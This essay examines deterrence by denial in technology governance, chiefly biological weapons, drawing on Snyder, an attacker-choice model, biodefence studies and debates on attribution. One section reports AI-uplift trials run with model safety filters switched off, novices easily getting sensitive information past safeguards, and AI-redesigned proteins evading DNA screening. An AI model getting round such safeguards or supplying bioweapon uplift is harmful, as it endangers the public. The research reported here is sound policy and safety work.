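# Deterrence by denial within the governance of emerging technologies

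## What deterrence by denial is and how it differs from other measures

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it will probably fail, or that it will gain little even if it works. A country that could spot a new pathogen within days and vaccinate people soon after would give a hostile state or terrorist group less reason to release one. Deterrence by denial is usually contrasted with deterrence by punishment, in which the defender threatens the attacker with later retaliation, sanctions or prison. Strategists drew this distinction during the Cold War, with Soviet armies and American nuclear weapons in mind. Governments and researchers now apply it to biotechnology, artificial intelligence, drones and satellites. Many of these technologies are dual-use, meaning the same equipment or knowledge serves both peaceful and harmful ends, and someone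 who misuses them may be hard to identify.

Denial measures such as vaccines, patched software and missile interceptors limit the damage if an attack comes anyway, so money spent on them is rarely a complete waste. It is much harder to establish whether they discourage anyone from attacking. In the essay "Doubting deterrence by denial", C.K. argued that the strategy has limits its supporters tend to overlook. C.K. also asked where denial belongs in the wider set of governance measures used to reduce a technology's risks, and which of the others, such as norms, treaties, export controls and threats of punishment, should offset its side effects.

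### Snyder's distinction

The distinction comes from a 1959 Princeton research monograph by Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) then tried to combine deterrence and defense, which writers on strategy had kept apart, in a single theory.

Before nuclear weapons, nobody much needed such a theory. Snyder wrote in a review article of the same period that deterrence was "more or less a function of an efficient capacity for defense". An army that could beat an invader also discouraged him from trying. Nuclear weapons broke that link because a government could now threaten to destroy an enemy's cities without being able to stop his army at the border.

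Snyder's 1960 definition of deterrence by denial, quoted in *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023), required forces that could "block the enemy's military forces from making territorial gains". Deterrence by punishment meant the threat of nuclear retaliation. Later definitions of denial don't refer to territory. The Royal Australian Navy's annotated bibliography, *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), describes making hostile actions "infeasible or unlikely to succeed", which could apply equally to a computer virus or an anti-satellite weapon. It also stresses that the defender has to signal a credible capability and shape what the other side perceives.

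Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* uses Snyder's 1959 monograph to compare deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial. Punishment would do enormous damage, and for that reason the defender may hesitate to carry it out, especially if the attacker can respond in kind. With denial, the attacker can be fairly sure of meeting resistance, though it will do less damage. The attacker can also estimate that damage more easily, because much of the relevant information is public. NATO faced the weakness of punishment for decades. Its ground forces were far inferior to the Soviet Union's, so it relied on American nuclear weapons, and once Soviet weapons could reach the American mainland, Europeans began to doubt that the United States would use its own.

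Much of denial's appeal for newer technologies has the same source. A vaccinated population is immune even if its government lacks resolve. Zilincik and Sweijs point out that denial also does not depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act.

Snyder acknowledged that denial and punishment overlap. Troops who block an invasion also kill invaders, so they harm the attacker as well as obstruct it. Forces on the ground can also make a threat of punishment more believable. One of Snyder's examples, which Yamashita discusses, is a "tripwire" of American soldiers stationed on a European border. There are too few of them to stop a Soviet army, but enough that their deaths would make it hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

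In *Deterrence is Integrated in Theory, but not in Practice*, Costlow (2025) argues that such distinctions have often confused people as much as they have helped, and have obscured how deterrence works as a whole. He thinks the US government makes this worse by publishing separate policy documents on national defence, nuclear posture and missile defence.

### A model of the attacker's choice

Costlow has a point, since an attacker makes one decision and everything the defender does feeds into it. A small model shows how. Suppose an actor attacks when

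pB − c − qS > R

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is what he spends to mount it. The chance that someone identifies and punishes him is q, and S is what he loses if that happens. R is what he gets by holding back. All six numbers are the attacker's estimates, and the true values affect his decision only so far as he knows them.

The distinction between denial and punishment survives in this picture, as a record of which term each instrument moves:

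| Instrument | Terms it moves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Defences, such as vaccines, hardened software or interceptors | p and B | The attack fails more often, or achieves less when it works |
| Export controls | c and p | The means cost more, and home-made substitutes work less well |
| Threats of punishment | q and S | Investigators find the attacker more often, or he loses more when they do |
| Norms and treaties | mainly R and S | Restraint brings benefits, and a violation costs standing, trade or aid |

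For an attacker with p = 0.5, B = 100, c = 10, q = 0.1, S = 100 and R = 0, the attack is worth 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, so he goes ahead. If better defences reduce p to 0.2, the attack is worth 0. At p = 0.15 it is worth −5, and he does not attack. Defences that would still fail about one time in seven are therefore enough to deter him.

If B is 1,000 and the other values stay the same, the attacker goes ahead unless p falls below 0.02. Such an attacker might be a state that believes its survival is at stake, or a sect that wants mass death for its own sake. The defence that stopped the first attacker leaves this one with an expected gain of 130.

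In general, the break-even chance of success is (R + c + qS) / B. Defences have to push p below that figure, and the other instruments help by raising it. Suppose better attribution raises q from 0.1 to 0.3. The first attacker's break-even point rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the defences don't have to reduce p nearly as much. The second attacker's rises only from 0.02 to 0.04, which is still very hard for defences to meet. The instruments therefore support one another, but this helps least against the people who most want to attack.

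The sum also changes when an attacker can try again at little extra expense. If the first attacker spends his 10 once and then makes ten independent attempts, each with a 0.15 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 80 per cent. Even if the risk of punishment over the whole campaign triples to 0.3, the campaign is worth about 40 to him, although a single attempt was not worth making. Attackers who work through software can often repeat attempts in this way, while those who need a new physical weapon each time usually cannot.

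Resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover quickly, belongs with the defences in the table. It lowers B without changing p. In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto (2022) objects that absorbing an attack is not the same as discouraging one. He accepts that a resilient network might deter an adversary ordered to break into the same place again, but thinks it unlikely to stop one who came to steal data. That fits the model, because the thief's B does not depend on how quickly the network recovers.

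Yamashita takes a similar but older formula from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. The letters have different meanings here: p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost to the aggressor, R is the damage he expects to suffer and B is his gain. The formula uses a single probability and assumes that the aggressor gains only if the defender does not respond. That is a reasonable simplification for a Cold War border, but it works badly if, for example, engineers clean up a poisoned water supply within hours and the police never find the culprit. In that case denial succeeds and punishment fails, so one probability cannot describe both.

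The model can help analysts avoid the common mistake of crediting one instrument with changing a term that a different instrument affects. It is not meant to show how attackers actually decide. Soesanto notes that adversaries in cyberspace probably weigh costs and benefits differently from one another, if they weigh them at all. The numbers above are invented, and no one could measure B for a real terrorist group.

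### Four things people confuse with it

Zilincik and Sweijs complain that deterrence by denial has become an umbrella term for actions that have little in common. They propose separating denial from deterrence altogether and define denial as a strategy aimed at frustrating an adversary's military power. They sort its forms by time and place: eliminating capabilities before the adversary can use them, delaying forces on the way to their target, degrading them in battle, and reducing the effect at home afterwards. This is a useful catalogue of ways to frustrate an enemy, but much of it would work just as well on an enemy who didn't know it was happening, whereas deterrence requires the enemy to know.

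Deterrence by denial is most similar to **plain defence**, which covers measures that reduce the harm of an attack, whether or not the attacker knows of them. Yamashita quotes Snyder as saying that deterrence works on the enemy's "intentions", while defence reduces his "capability" to do damage. Suppose a secret defence cuts the true chance of success from 0.5 to 0.15, but the attacker in the example still believes it is 0.5. He attacks and will probably fail, so the measure defends well but does not deter him. A convincing bluff would deter him without providing any defence, so nothing would stop him if he saw through it.

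Defense can succeed even when deterrence fails, as a 1967 border clash between India and China shows. India had placed troops in difficult Himalayan terrain to deny China any gains there. China attacked anyway, but as Zilincik and Sweijs recount, its army made no inroads and pulled back. Soesanto also distinguishes defense from deterrence in computing. Any society that relies on computers needs cybersecurity, but cybersecurity becomes deterrence by denial only when it also serves as a signal to adversaries.

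**Technology denial** has little in common with deterrence by denial besides the word "denial". Officials use the term for export controls that stop a rival from buying goods such as advanced chips or laboratory equipment. Export controls are a kind of access control, which keeps the means of attack, such as materials, equipment, knowledge or AI models, from would-be attackers. Under deterrence by denial, the attacker may well have the means, but the defender withholds what the attacker hopes to gain. Access controls also work on attackers who do not know about them, because a group that cannot get the equipment cannot attack, however confident it is. The two approaches overlap somewhat, because people who know that a component is hard to obtain will raise their estimate of c, and a few may give up before they start.

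**Dissuasion** means persuading an actor not to develop a weapon. Everyday usage does not distinguish it from deterrence. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019), a commentary, defines deterrence as "dissuading someone from doing something" by making the costs look greater than the benefit. The distinction matters because an attacker who has already built a weapon no longer has to pay to develop it. Suppose the first attacker must spend 40 to develop his weapon and 10 to use it, and can use it only once. Before development, the project is worth 50 − 40 − 10 − 10 = −10, so he does not begin. Once he has built the weapon, using it is worth 50 − 10 − 10 = 30. The same defences that would dissuade him from developing the weapon would fail to deter him from using it. Defenders therefore have a reason to act before rivals have paid for development.

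**Offensive disruption** is the furthest the term "deterrence by denial" has been stretched. In *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace*, Lonergan (2021), writing as Erica Borghard with Shawn Lonergan, argued that a logic of punishment borrowed from nuclear strategy does not suit cyberspace and that denial would work better. Their version of denial goes well beyond stronger defences. As Soesanto describes the article, it divides deterrence by denial into a defensive part and a part that keeps the adversary from succeeding on the battlefield. The second part relies on operations against the adversary's own hacking tools, infrastructure and organisations. The closest existing practice is the US military's policy of "defend forward", under which its cyber forces act against adversaries before those adversaries strike.

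Operations of this kind seem better classed as the elimination of capabilities, which is where Zilincik and Sweijs put Stuxnet, the malware with which Israel and the United States sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. Most of the effect comes from the disruption itself and would occur even if the attacker did not expect it. There is still a case for calling these operations denial, because an attacker who expects to lose his servers shortly before an attack has a lower p, and rebuilding them raises c. If he gives up for that reason, he was deterred in Snyder's sense.

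Soesanto also objects that defend forward builds on persistent engagement, a doctrine which holds that cyber forces must contest adversaries continuously. Two of its architects, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, proposed it because they thought deterrence was not a credible strategy for cyberspace. Soesanto notes that US Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, around the 2018 midterm elections, and went after Trickbot, a criminal malware network, before the 2020 presidential election, but both recovered. It is unclear whether the operations deterred anyone, and he thinks they may have created enmity instead. The strongest reason to give defend forward a separate name is its side effects. Patching one's own hospital computers threatens nobody, but breaking into someone else's network is a kind of attack, even when the purpose is protective.

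### Three kinds of denial

Forms of deterrence by denial also differ in ways that matter for policy. A defender can take active measures, take passive measures, or remove the benefit of acting covertly. All three are relevant to biological weapons. According to *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), the United States still lacks a holistic strategy for deterring these weapons. The study, by the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, drew on interviews and two expert workshops.

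The first two terms are familiar from military writing on defence. Active measures attack the weapon or whatever carries it, as an interceptor attacks a missile. Passive measures, such as masks, shelters and vaccines, make the target harder to hurt. In the model, active measures mostly lower p, while passive measures can lower p by preventing the harm or B by reducing it.

The third kind of denial, removing the benefit of acting covertly, is less familiar but suits biological weapons particularly well. A state might release a disease because it hopes everyone will take the outbreak for a natural one. Much of the benefit, B, then depends on nobody finding out, because the state wants to weaken its rival without a war. Laboratories that can tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak remove that part of B, even if no retaliation follows. They also raise q, which belongs to deterrence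 by punishment, so this kind of denial falls near the border between denial and punishment, which Snyder said nobody could draw sharply.

American officials also treat denial and the threat of a response as compatible. Melissa Tune reported on the framework's launch in March 2026 for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the US defence body that sponsored the study. She describes a drive to ensure that no adversary benefits from using biological agents, which is the aim of deterrence by denial. At the same event, Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary in charge of the policy, warned that the United States keeps a wide range of response options.

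### The argument for denial in four premises

Supporters of denial seldom set out everything they are relying on. For defences to make the world safer by deterring attacks, four things have to be true:

1. Defences can lower the attacker's expected gain enough.
2. Attackers notice this and believe it.
3. They do not switch to something as harmful.
4. The defences do not themselves provoke rivals or help attackers.

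What counts as "enough" in the first premise depends on the attacker. A defence that deters most criminals may not deter a sect.

The second premise separates deterrence from defence. It also conflicts with the ordinary instinct to keep defences secret, because a defender who proves that a system works may have to reveal how it works, and therefore how to get round it.

The third concerns displacement, an attacker's move to another weapon, method or target when the first is blocked. In the model, displacement is part of R, because an attacker who holds back from one attack is free to try another. Suppose the first attacker has a second plan that is worth 20 to him. As soon as p falls below 0.4, he drops the original plan and carries out the second. Anyone who watched only the original threat would record a success. Over years, the same pressure can change what states build. They may develop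 a wider range of weapons, called horizontal proliferation here, instead of more or stronger weapons of one kind, called vertical proliferation.

The fourth premise is based on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Interceptors protect a country from attack, but they would also protect it from retaliation for an attack it had started, and its rivals will recognise this. Attackers can also learn from research meant for defence.

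Some of the premises matter more than others. If attackers never hear of a vaccine programme, the second premise fails, but the vaccines still save lives and the defender loses only the deterrent effect. If the fourth premise fails, the result is more serious, because the defences could leave a country in more danger than it faced without them, and building more would make this worse. Its government would then need another measure, such as an agreement that lets rivals see what happens inside biodefence laboratories.

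## Whether defences can be strong enough to deter: the case of biological weapons

Supporters of denial have worked out their proposals most fully for biological weapons, which makes them a good test of the first premise, that defences can lower an attacker's expected gain enough to deter an attack. Supporters are optimistic partly because a disease needs days or weeks to spread through a population, which gives doctors time to intervene, whereas a nuclear weapon does most of its damage at once.

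### The case for making attacks futile

Hostile governments saw during the COVID-19 pandemic how badly the United States coped with a new disease. In *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (2021), Parthemore and Weber, both former Pentagon officials, shared the fear that some of these governments would now take more interest in biological weapons. But they thought the pandemic had also proved that the tools for stopping an outbreak exist. They wanted the Pentagon to make mass-casualty attacks so ineffective that an attacker would see no point in them.

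In the defence Parthemore and Weber describe, laboratories read the genes of an unfamiliar pathogen soon after it appears. Scientists use the sequence to design a diagnostic test and then a vaccine, and the authorities distribute both before the disease has spread far. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Korea developed a test in two weeks. One American vaccine candidate went to clinical trials after little more than a month, and the remaining work took about 11 months, compared with the usual ten years or more. Parthemore and Weber put much of this down to platform technologies such as mRNA vaccines, which let manufacturers adapt one production process to each pathogen. A defender with a good platform doesn't have to guess years ahead which disease an attacker will choose.

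Anthrax needs a different defence because it does not spread from person to person, which leaves no chain of infection to break. They recommended having protective equipment, antibiotics and vaccination in place before an attack.

They also wanted adversaries to see the preparations. Between 2011 and 2015, the United States and South Korea rehearsed their response to a North Korean biological attack in the Able Response exercises. According to Parthemore and Weber, the exercises were partly meant to make North Korea's leaders question the value of attacking. It is hard to tell whether they did, because although North Korea has not attacked, it has not fought a major war in that time either. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March 2026 workshop at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants thought North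 Korea probably still intends to spread biological agents over large areas of South Korea if a large war breaks out.

Parthemore and Weber trusted denial enough to recommend that the United States stop using nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks. They considered the nuclear threat risky and less likely to work. They still relied partly on punishment, expecting the risk of retaliation to help deter a large anthrax attack.

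Both had helped to organise an earlier workshop on the same idea, hosted in August 2019 by Sandia National Laboratories and the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute. *Making Bioweapons Obsolete* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2019) summarises the discussions and gives smallpox as the best existing example of denial. The United States holds enough vaccine for every American, so if an attacker released the disease there, the country would already have the remedy.

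The workshop summary compares two kinds of attacker. The terrorist wants mass casualties and uses fairly simple technology to release an airborne agent over a large population. He has nothing the defender can threaten, so the summary lists only a plausible defence as a way to deter him. The rival state wants a military or strategic advantage and values stealth. It may keep an attack too small to provoke retaliation, and it may use agents that existing sensors don't recognise. To deter such a state, the summary lists declared policies, red lines and norms as well as a plausible defence.

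Deterrence by denial faces difficulties with both terrorists and states. A terrorist who wants to die for his cause may not mind a high chance of failure, while a state does mind but has the scientists to look for ways round the defence. Some participants at the workshop thought a plausible defence might be enough to deter attackers. Others replied that attackers may not reason logically, or may use biological weapons in desperation, whether or not the weapons work.

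### Five conditions, and how the United States meets them

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches in the biodefence programme at George Mason University, thinks the defences are nowhere near good enough. Her essay appears in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection from NTI (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. She lists five things a credible biodefence would need:

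1. surveillance that detects and identifies a dangerous agent quickly
2. a public health system that can cope with a long emergency
3. a drug industry that can develop countermeasures fast and adapt them to the agent
4. good communication and coordination at every level of government
5. the cooperation of the public

COVID-19 showed that most of these were missing. American authorities were slow to detect and identify the virus, and federal health agencies gave confusing and changing advice. Patients overwhelmed the health system, and the distribution of tests, protective equipment and vaccines was disorganised. Many people refused vaccines and masks, and some state authorities, including Florida's, deliberately ignored federal guidance. Only the development of the vaccine went well, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that it relied on scientists in several countries to characterise the virus.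 That help might not come if an attacker first built a coalition against its target.

Parthemore and Weber concluded from the same events that the tools were revolutionary but had been used clumsily. But they also said that denial would be credible only if Americans and their leaders were united against biological threats. This is a large concession, because an attacker judges the whole system, including the politicians, and will not be much deterred by a vaccine that a third of the target population might refuse.

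Ben Ouagrham-Gormley contrasts this with missile defence, which one government department can run by itself. Biodefence needs federal agencies, states, local governments and ordinary people to do their part, and any of them can fail. If each of her five conditions independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding in a crisis, all five would hold only about a third of the time. This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a defence with one weak part, such as late vaccines, still saves many lives. But it shows why strength in one area, even a dramatic one, may do little to change an attacker's estimate.

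Detection has been a particular disappointment. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government set up BioWatch, a network of sensors intended to give early warning of a biological release. The 2019 workshop's comparison counts BioWatch as part of the defence against terrorists. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, it still produced persistent false alarms after two decades of development, and staff still had to remove the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants at the Livermore workshop were more positive, welcoming 20 years of improvement in surveillance methods, including those in BioWatch. Better sensors would not solve the problem the participants did complain about, which was that decision-makers generally do not know what to do with the data or whose job it is to act on them.

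Scientists already knew the H5N1 bird flu virus well when it spread among dairy cows in 2024. Even so, American officials said manufacturers would need up to 130 days to produce 125 million doses of vaccine. Each person would need two doses, so this would protect about 62 million people, less than a fifth of the US population.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further and argues that denial could backfire. She thinks a government that boasts of its readiness while its defences are weak may encourage states and terrorists to develop biological weapons. Rivals may mistake the preparations for weapons work, and constant official warnings make the weapons look cheap and easy. Her best evidence is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy leader of al-Qaeda. He wrote that the enemy had drawn his group's attention to these weapons by repeatedly voicing concern about how simple they were to produce.

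The memo supports only part of her argument. Al-Zawahiri also mentioned that defence against the weapons was very difficult, which suggests that a good defence would have made them less attractive. The memo does not show that a false claim of readiness attracts attackers. An attacker who recognises that the claim is false returns to his earlier estimate of his chances of success. The claim is more likely to do harm at home, because officials who believe it may neglect other measures.

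The institutions have weakened since she wrote, even as the technology has improved. Buchanan and colleagues say the United States is standing down various biosecurity institutions and biodefence capacities, including the White House function that coordinated them. The country has also withdrawn from the World Health Organization. The National Biodefense Strategy and the Pentagon's Biodefense Posture Review remain in force, but neither the National Security Strategy nor the National Defense Strategy of 2025 mentions biological threats. The Livermore participants thought successive governments had made sensible plans but failed to carry them out.

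Budgets follow the same pattern, rising after a shock, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, Ebola or COVID-19, and falling when people lose interest, or sometimes sooner. Parthemore and Weber complained that the Biden administration's first defence budget, written during the pandemic, cut the Pentagon's main programme for reducing biological threats with foreign partners by nearly 45 per cent. By 2026, participants at Livermore said that cuts to the relevant agencies were leaving the country unprepared for a pandemic.

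This cycle especially harms vaccine programmes because factories need steady orders. The government had paid for domestic plants to make influenza vaccine and other countermeasures, but Singh and colleagues report that several had since closed or come under foreign ownership. In 2026, companies told the Livermore workshop that they could not commit to biodefence at scale without a credible sign that government demand would last, and they recommended multi-year funding from Congress. Others at the workshop noted that such funding has been uneven, citing the federal agency that pays for the advanced development of vaccines and treatments. Public scepticism towards vaccines also continues to undermine these programmes. Of the five conditions, the third looks more achievable than it did in 2020, while coordination and public cooperation look worse.

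### Dissuasion through difficulty

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather rely on dissuasion, which means persuading states and terrorists never to start making biological weapons. These weapons are hard to make, and she wants governments to say so forcefully and often instead of repeating that anyone could make them.

In her account, the main obstacle is skill. Materials and equipment are fairly easy to obtain because hospitals and companies use them too. But living organisms are fragile and unpredictable, and people learn to handle them through years of practice, much of which nobody can write down. A programme also needs specialists from several fields who talk to one another. Secrecy gets in the way of this, because leaders who fear discovery split their staff into small groups and forbid them to share what they know. Four programmes illustrate the point:

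| Programme | Duration | Advantages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1974 to 1996 | State funds, imported equipment, foreign help | Large quantities of two agents, but no effective weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect | 1990 to 1995 | Money, trained scientists, legal protection as a religion | Failure at every stage |
| United States | 27 years, ending in 1969 | About $700 million, scientists from major universities | A small arsenal of bombs, but no missile |
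| Soviet Union | About 60 years | Billions of dollars | Weapons from known diseases, but none from newly engineered ones |

Iraq bought equipment that nobody in its programme knew how to use properly. Its political leaders also interfered in technical decisions, as did the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo. The Soviet Union, too, struggled to pass knowledge from one site to another. When it asked Vector, a laboratory with experienced virologists, to produce a weapon that another facility had already designed, the work took five years, even with the original designers there to train the staff.

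The record is good evidence that a small group will probably fail, but it is less reassuring about large states. The United States and the Soviet Union did obtain working weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the results did not justify the expense, but the weapons were still a danger to anyone within range. A government with patience and money can persist despite the difficulty.

Experts still disagree about how high the technical barriers to biological weapons are. Buchanan and colleagues list among the main conclusions of their workshop that these barriers seem low and that nobody has a good explanation for the near-total absence of biological attacks. Yet participants in the workshop's session on terrorism concluded that a usable weapon would remain too complex for individuals and small apocalyptic groups. They also suggested that larger terrorist groups hold back partly because they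 want dramatic attacks for which they can take credit, and a slow outbreak that looks natural is a poor way to get attention. If so, some of the restraint that supporters might attribute to denial or dissuasion would have happened anyway.

Dissuasion and denial are less opposed in practice than implied by the title of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's essay, which calls them "competing" policies. She also wants better detection and faster responses to disease, but she wants a civilian health agency to run them for the sake of public health, because rivals will be more suspicious of the Pentagon. The disagreement is about who manages the defences and what officials say about them.

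### What AI does to the difficulty

In 2024, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expected AI to change this situation very little. She argued that chatbots could supply information but not hands-on skill. Researchers have since tested both claims.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers trained them only in safety and the use of AI, and did not tell them which materials to use. They randomly assigned participants to use either the ordinary internet alone or the internet and the leading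 AI models of the time, with the models' biological safety filters switched off.

Access to AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though chance could explain that gap. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

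With only nine people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. The AI group also got further, with a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success.

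The effect was much larger on tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also outperformed experts working without AI on three of the four tests where the researchers could compare them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

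Together, the trials support the distinction between information and skill, but they weaken the reassurance that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew from it. She had argued that new tools create new problems, which only an experienced person can recognise and solve. Some of the tests in the second study measured this kind of troubleshooting, at least in written form. In the same study, the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. This is also worrying, because practice alone could increase the benefit.

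Both trials used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the laboratory result describes the barrier as it stood then. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific backgrounds write significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they can use a frontier model. The commission, an American panel on biodefence policy, gives no reference for these trials, and a plan is much easier to improve than laboratory technique. Still, dissuasion that depends on the weapon being hard to make will weaken as this help improves. Governments would do well to use the time this difficulty gives them to build other protections.

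### Threatened costs and the problem of proof

If defences are incomplete and biological attacks are getting easier, deterrence has to rely more on threats of punishment. American officials have been slow to organise such threats. The INSS framework, dated June 2025 but not published until March 2026, found no holistic American strategy for deterring biological weapons and concluded that the Pentagon could not deter these attacks alone.

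American denial has traditionally meant surveillance, medical countermeasures and managing the consequences of an attack. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (2026), Diane DiEuliis, a co-author of the framework, and James Giordano, who heads the National Defense University's centre for deterrence and weapons of mass destruction, call these measures essential but reactive. Even the best countermeasure takes time to develop and distribute, and an attacker may do the damage he wants in the meantime, for example if he needs an advantage for only six weeks and a vaccine takes six months to arrive.

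They would therefore add credible threats of a diplomatic, economic or military response, disrupt weapons programmes, and restrict access to materials, equipment and expertise. They admit that these measures could make programmes more secretive or hold back useful science.

Threats of punishment depend on attribution, which is unusually difficult for biological weapons. A missile can be traced to its launch site, but an outbreak may look natural for weeks, and even when investigators are sure that someone caused it, they may not know who. In his essay for the NTI collection, Gregory Lewis, who formerly led biosecurity research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that better attribution could reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10 to 25 per cent. He guessed that the hope of attacking secretly accounts for about half of the motive for seeking biological weapons,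 and that good attribution could remove at most half of that. These are one expert's guesses, as he makes clear, but they show why the benefit is limited, since attribution does not deter attackers who are happy to be identified.

Punishment also depends on governments acting once the attacker has been identified. In the model, q is the chance of identification multiplied by the chance that governments then punish him. Suppose investigators would identify him 80 per cent of the time, but governments would act on the finding in only a quarter of those cases. Then q is 0.2. Perfect identification would raise it only to 0.25, while doubling the governments' willingness to act would raise it to 0.4. For the first attacker in the earlier example, whose success is worth 100, the break-even chance of success would be 0.35 with perfect identification and 0.5 with the doubled willingness to act. Better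 laboratories are therefore a good investment only if governments also become more willing to act.

Responding to a biological attack is politically difficult. In another NTI essay, Amanda Moodie Muldowney of the National Defense University takes up a question that the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in 1961: what happens after detection? The victim cannot reply in kind, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons and most governments find them abhorrent. Few countries have said how they would respond instead, so a potential attacker has to guess. The victim may prefer to keep quiet about an attack that exposed the weakness of its hospitals. The accused can deny the attack, claim that the evidence is fabricated or blame the other side. At the UN Security Council, a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally, as Russia repeatedly did for Syria over chemical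 weapons.

For these reasons, an attacker may be content to be suspected as long as nobody can prove its guilt. Suspicion can even help a state that wants to frighten a neighbour, since the state gains little if the neighbour believes the outbreak was natural. If the neighbour suspects the truth but cannot persuade its allies, the state has frightened it and avoided a joint response. Hesitant allies can use the doubt as an excuse to do nothing. Lewis points out that barely plausible deniability may be enough when the attacker only needs to prevent sanctions from escalating into military intervention.

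How much proof the victim needs also depends on its power. The United States can retaliate alone, so it needs to convince only itself. A weaker country must persuade others, so it needs stronger evidence that it can make public. For such countries, better attribution would mean evidence that outsiders can check. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for investment in reference databases, methods for tracing a pathogen to its laboratory of origin, and software that can distinguish natural sequences from those designed by AI. Early detection also helps, because investigators can start before evidence is lost.

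Governments could also strengthen the second half of q by announcing in advance which responses they would consider. Iklé suggested that legislatures prepare laws that let leaders act quickly after a violation. Moodie Muldowney also sees promise in the courts. Germany, France and Sweden have pursued Syrian officials over chemical attacks under universal jurisdiction, which lets a country prosecute crimes committed elsewhere, and prosecutors could use the same principle against people who build or use biological weapons. The risk of an arrest warrant may worry individual scientists even if their government is unconcerned about sanctions.

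Attribution can discourage an attacker even if he could evade it. To hide his role, he has to give up some of what makes the weapon useful, such as its readiness or destructive power, and he can never be certain that he has succeeded. Lewis calls this "deterrence by difficulty".

### Which attackers partial defences deter

Partial defences are most effective at deterring a state that is considering a limited, secret attack for a modest advantage. Such a state has other options and much to lose, so a moderate fall in its chance of success may be enough to dissuade it. But it has the skill to design an attack that avoids the defences it knows about, and it may need its advantage only briefly. Deterring it must therefore rely at least as much on attribution, and on governments' willingness to act on it, as on vaccines.

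A government that is losing a major war is much harder to deter. It may use the weapon openly, in which case attribution is irrelevant, and it may think it has little left to lose. Vaccines and protective equipment for troops reduce what an attack can achieve on the battlefield, but the civilians of a large city are much harder to protect. Deterrence therefore has to depend mostly on the threat of severe retaliation. Parthemore and Weber's advice to withdraw the nuclear threat looks premature, at least until their proposed defences are in place or the United States has a conventional threat that an enemy would find as convincing.

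Diseases that could cause a pandemic are a partial exception, because a rational government has reason to avoid using them as weapons even if its enemy has no defence. The disease would probably spread back to the country that released it, and the philosophers Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in the NTI collection that such weapons have no strategic use.

Most terrorist groups with political aims already have little reason to use biological weapons. Defences can only reinforce their preference for explosives, though a calm and competent medical response would also reduce the panic they want to cause. No realistic vaccine programme will reduce the chance of success enough to deter small sects that seek mass death, and these sects may not fear punishment either. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, writing for NTI, conclude that the most effective strategy against non-state attackers is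 to limit their capabilities.

That means relying on access controls, which also have gaps. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports that in late 2025 researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them. The commission also notes that no federal rule requires AI developers to assess biological risks before releasing a model, and that anyone can download and modify an open model without the developer's oversight. So far, a lack of practical skill has stopped almost every group of this kind.

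## How to show that a defence works without revealing its weaknesses

The second premise is that attackers notice a defence and believe it works. A perfect defence that only a few officials knew about would deter nobody, even though it would stop every attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares secret military capabilities to the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador reveals the device only after an American general has ordered the attack.

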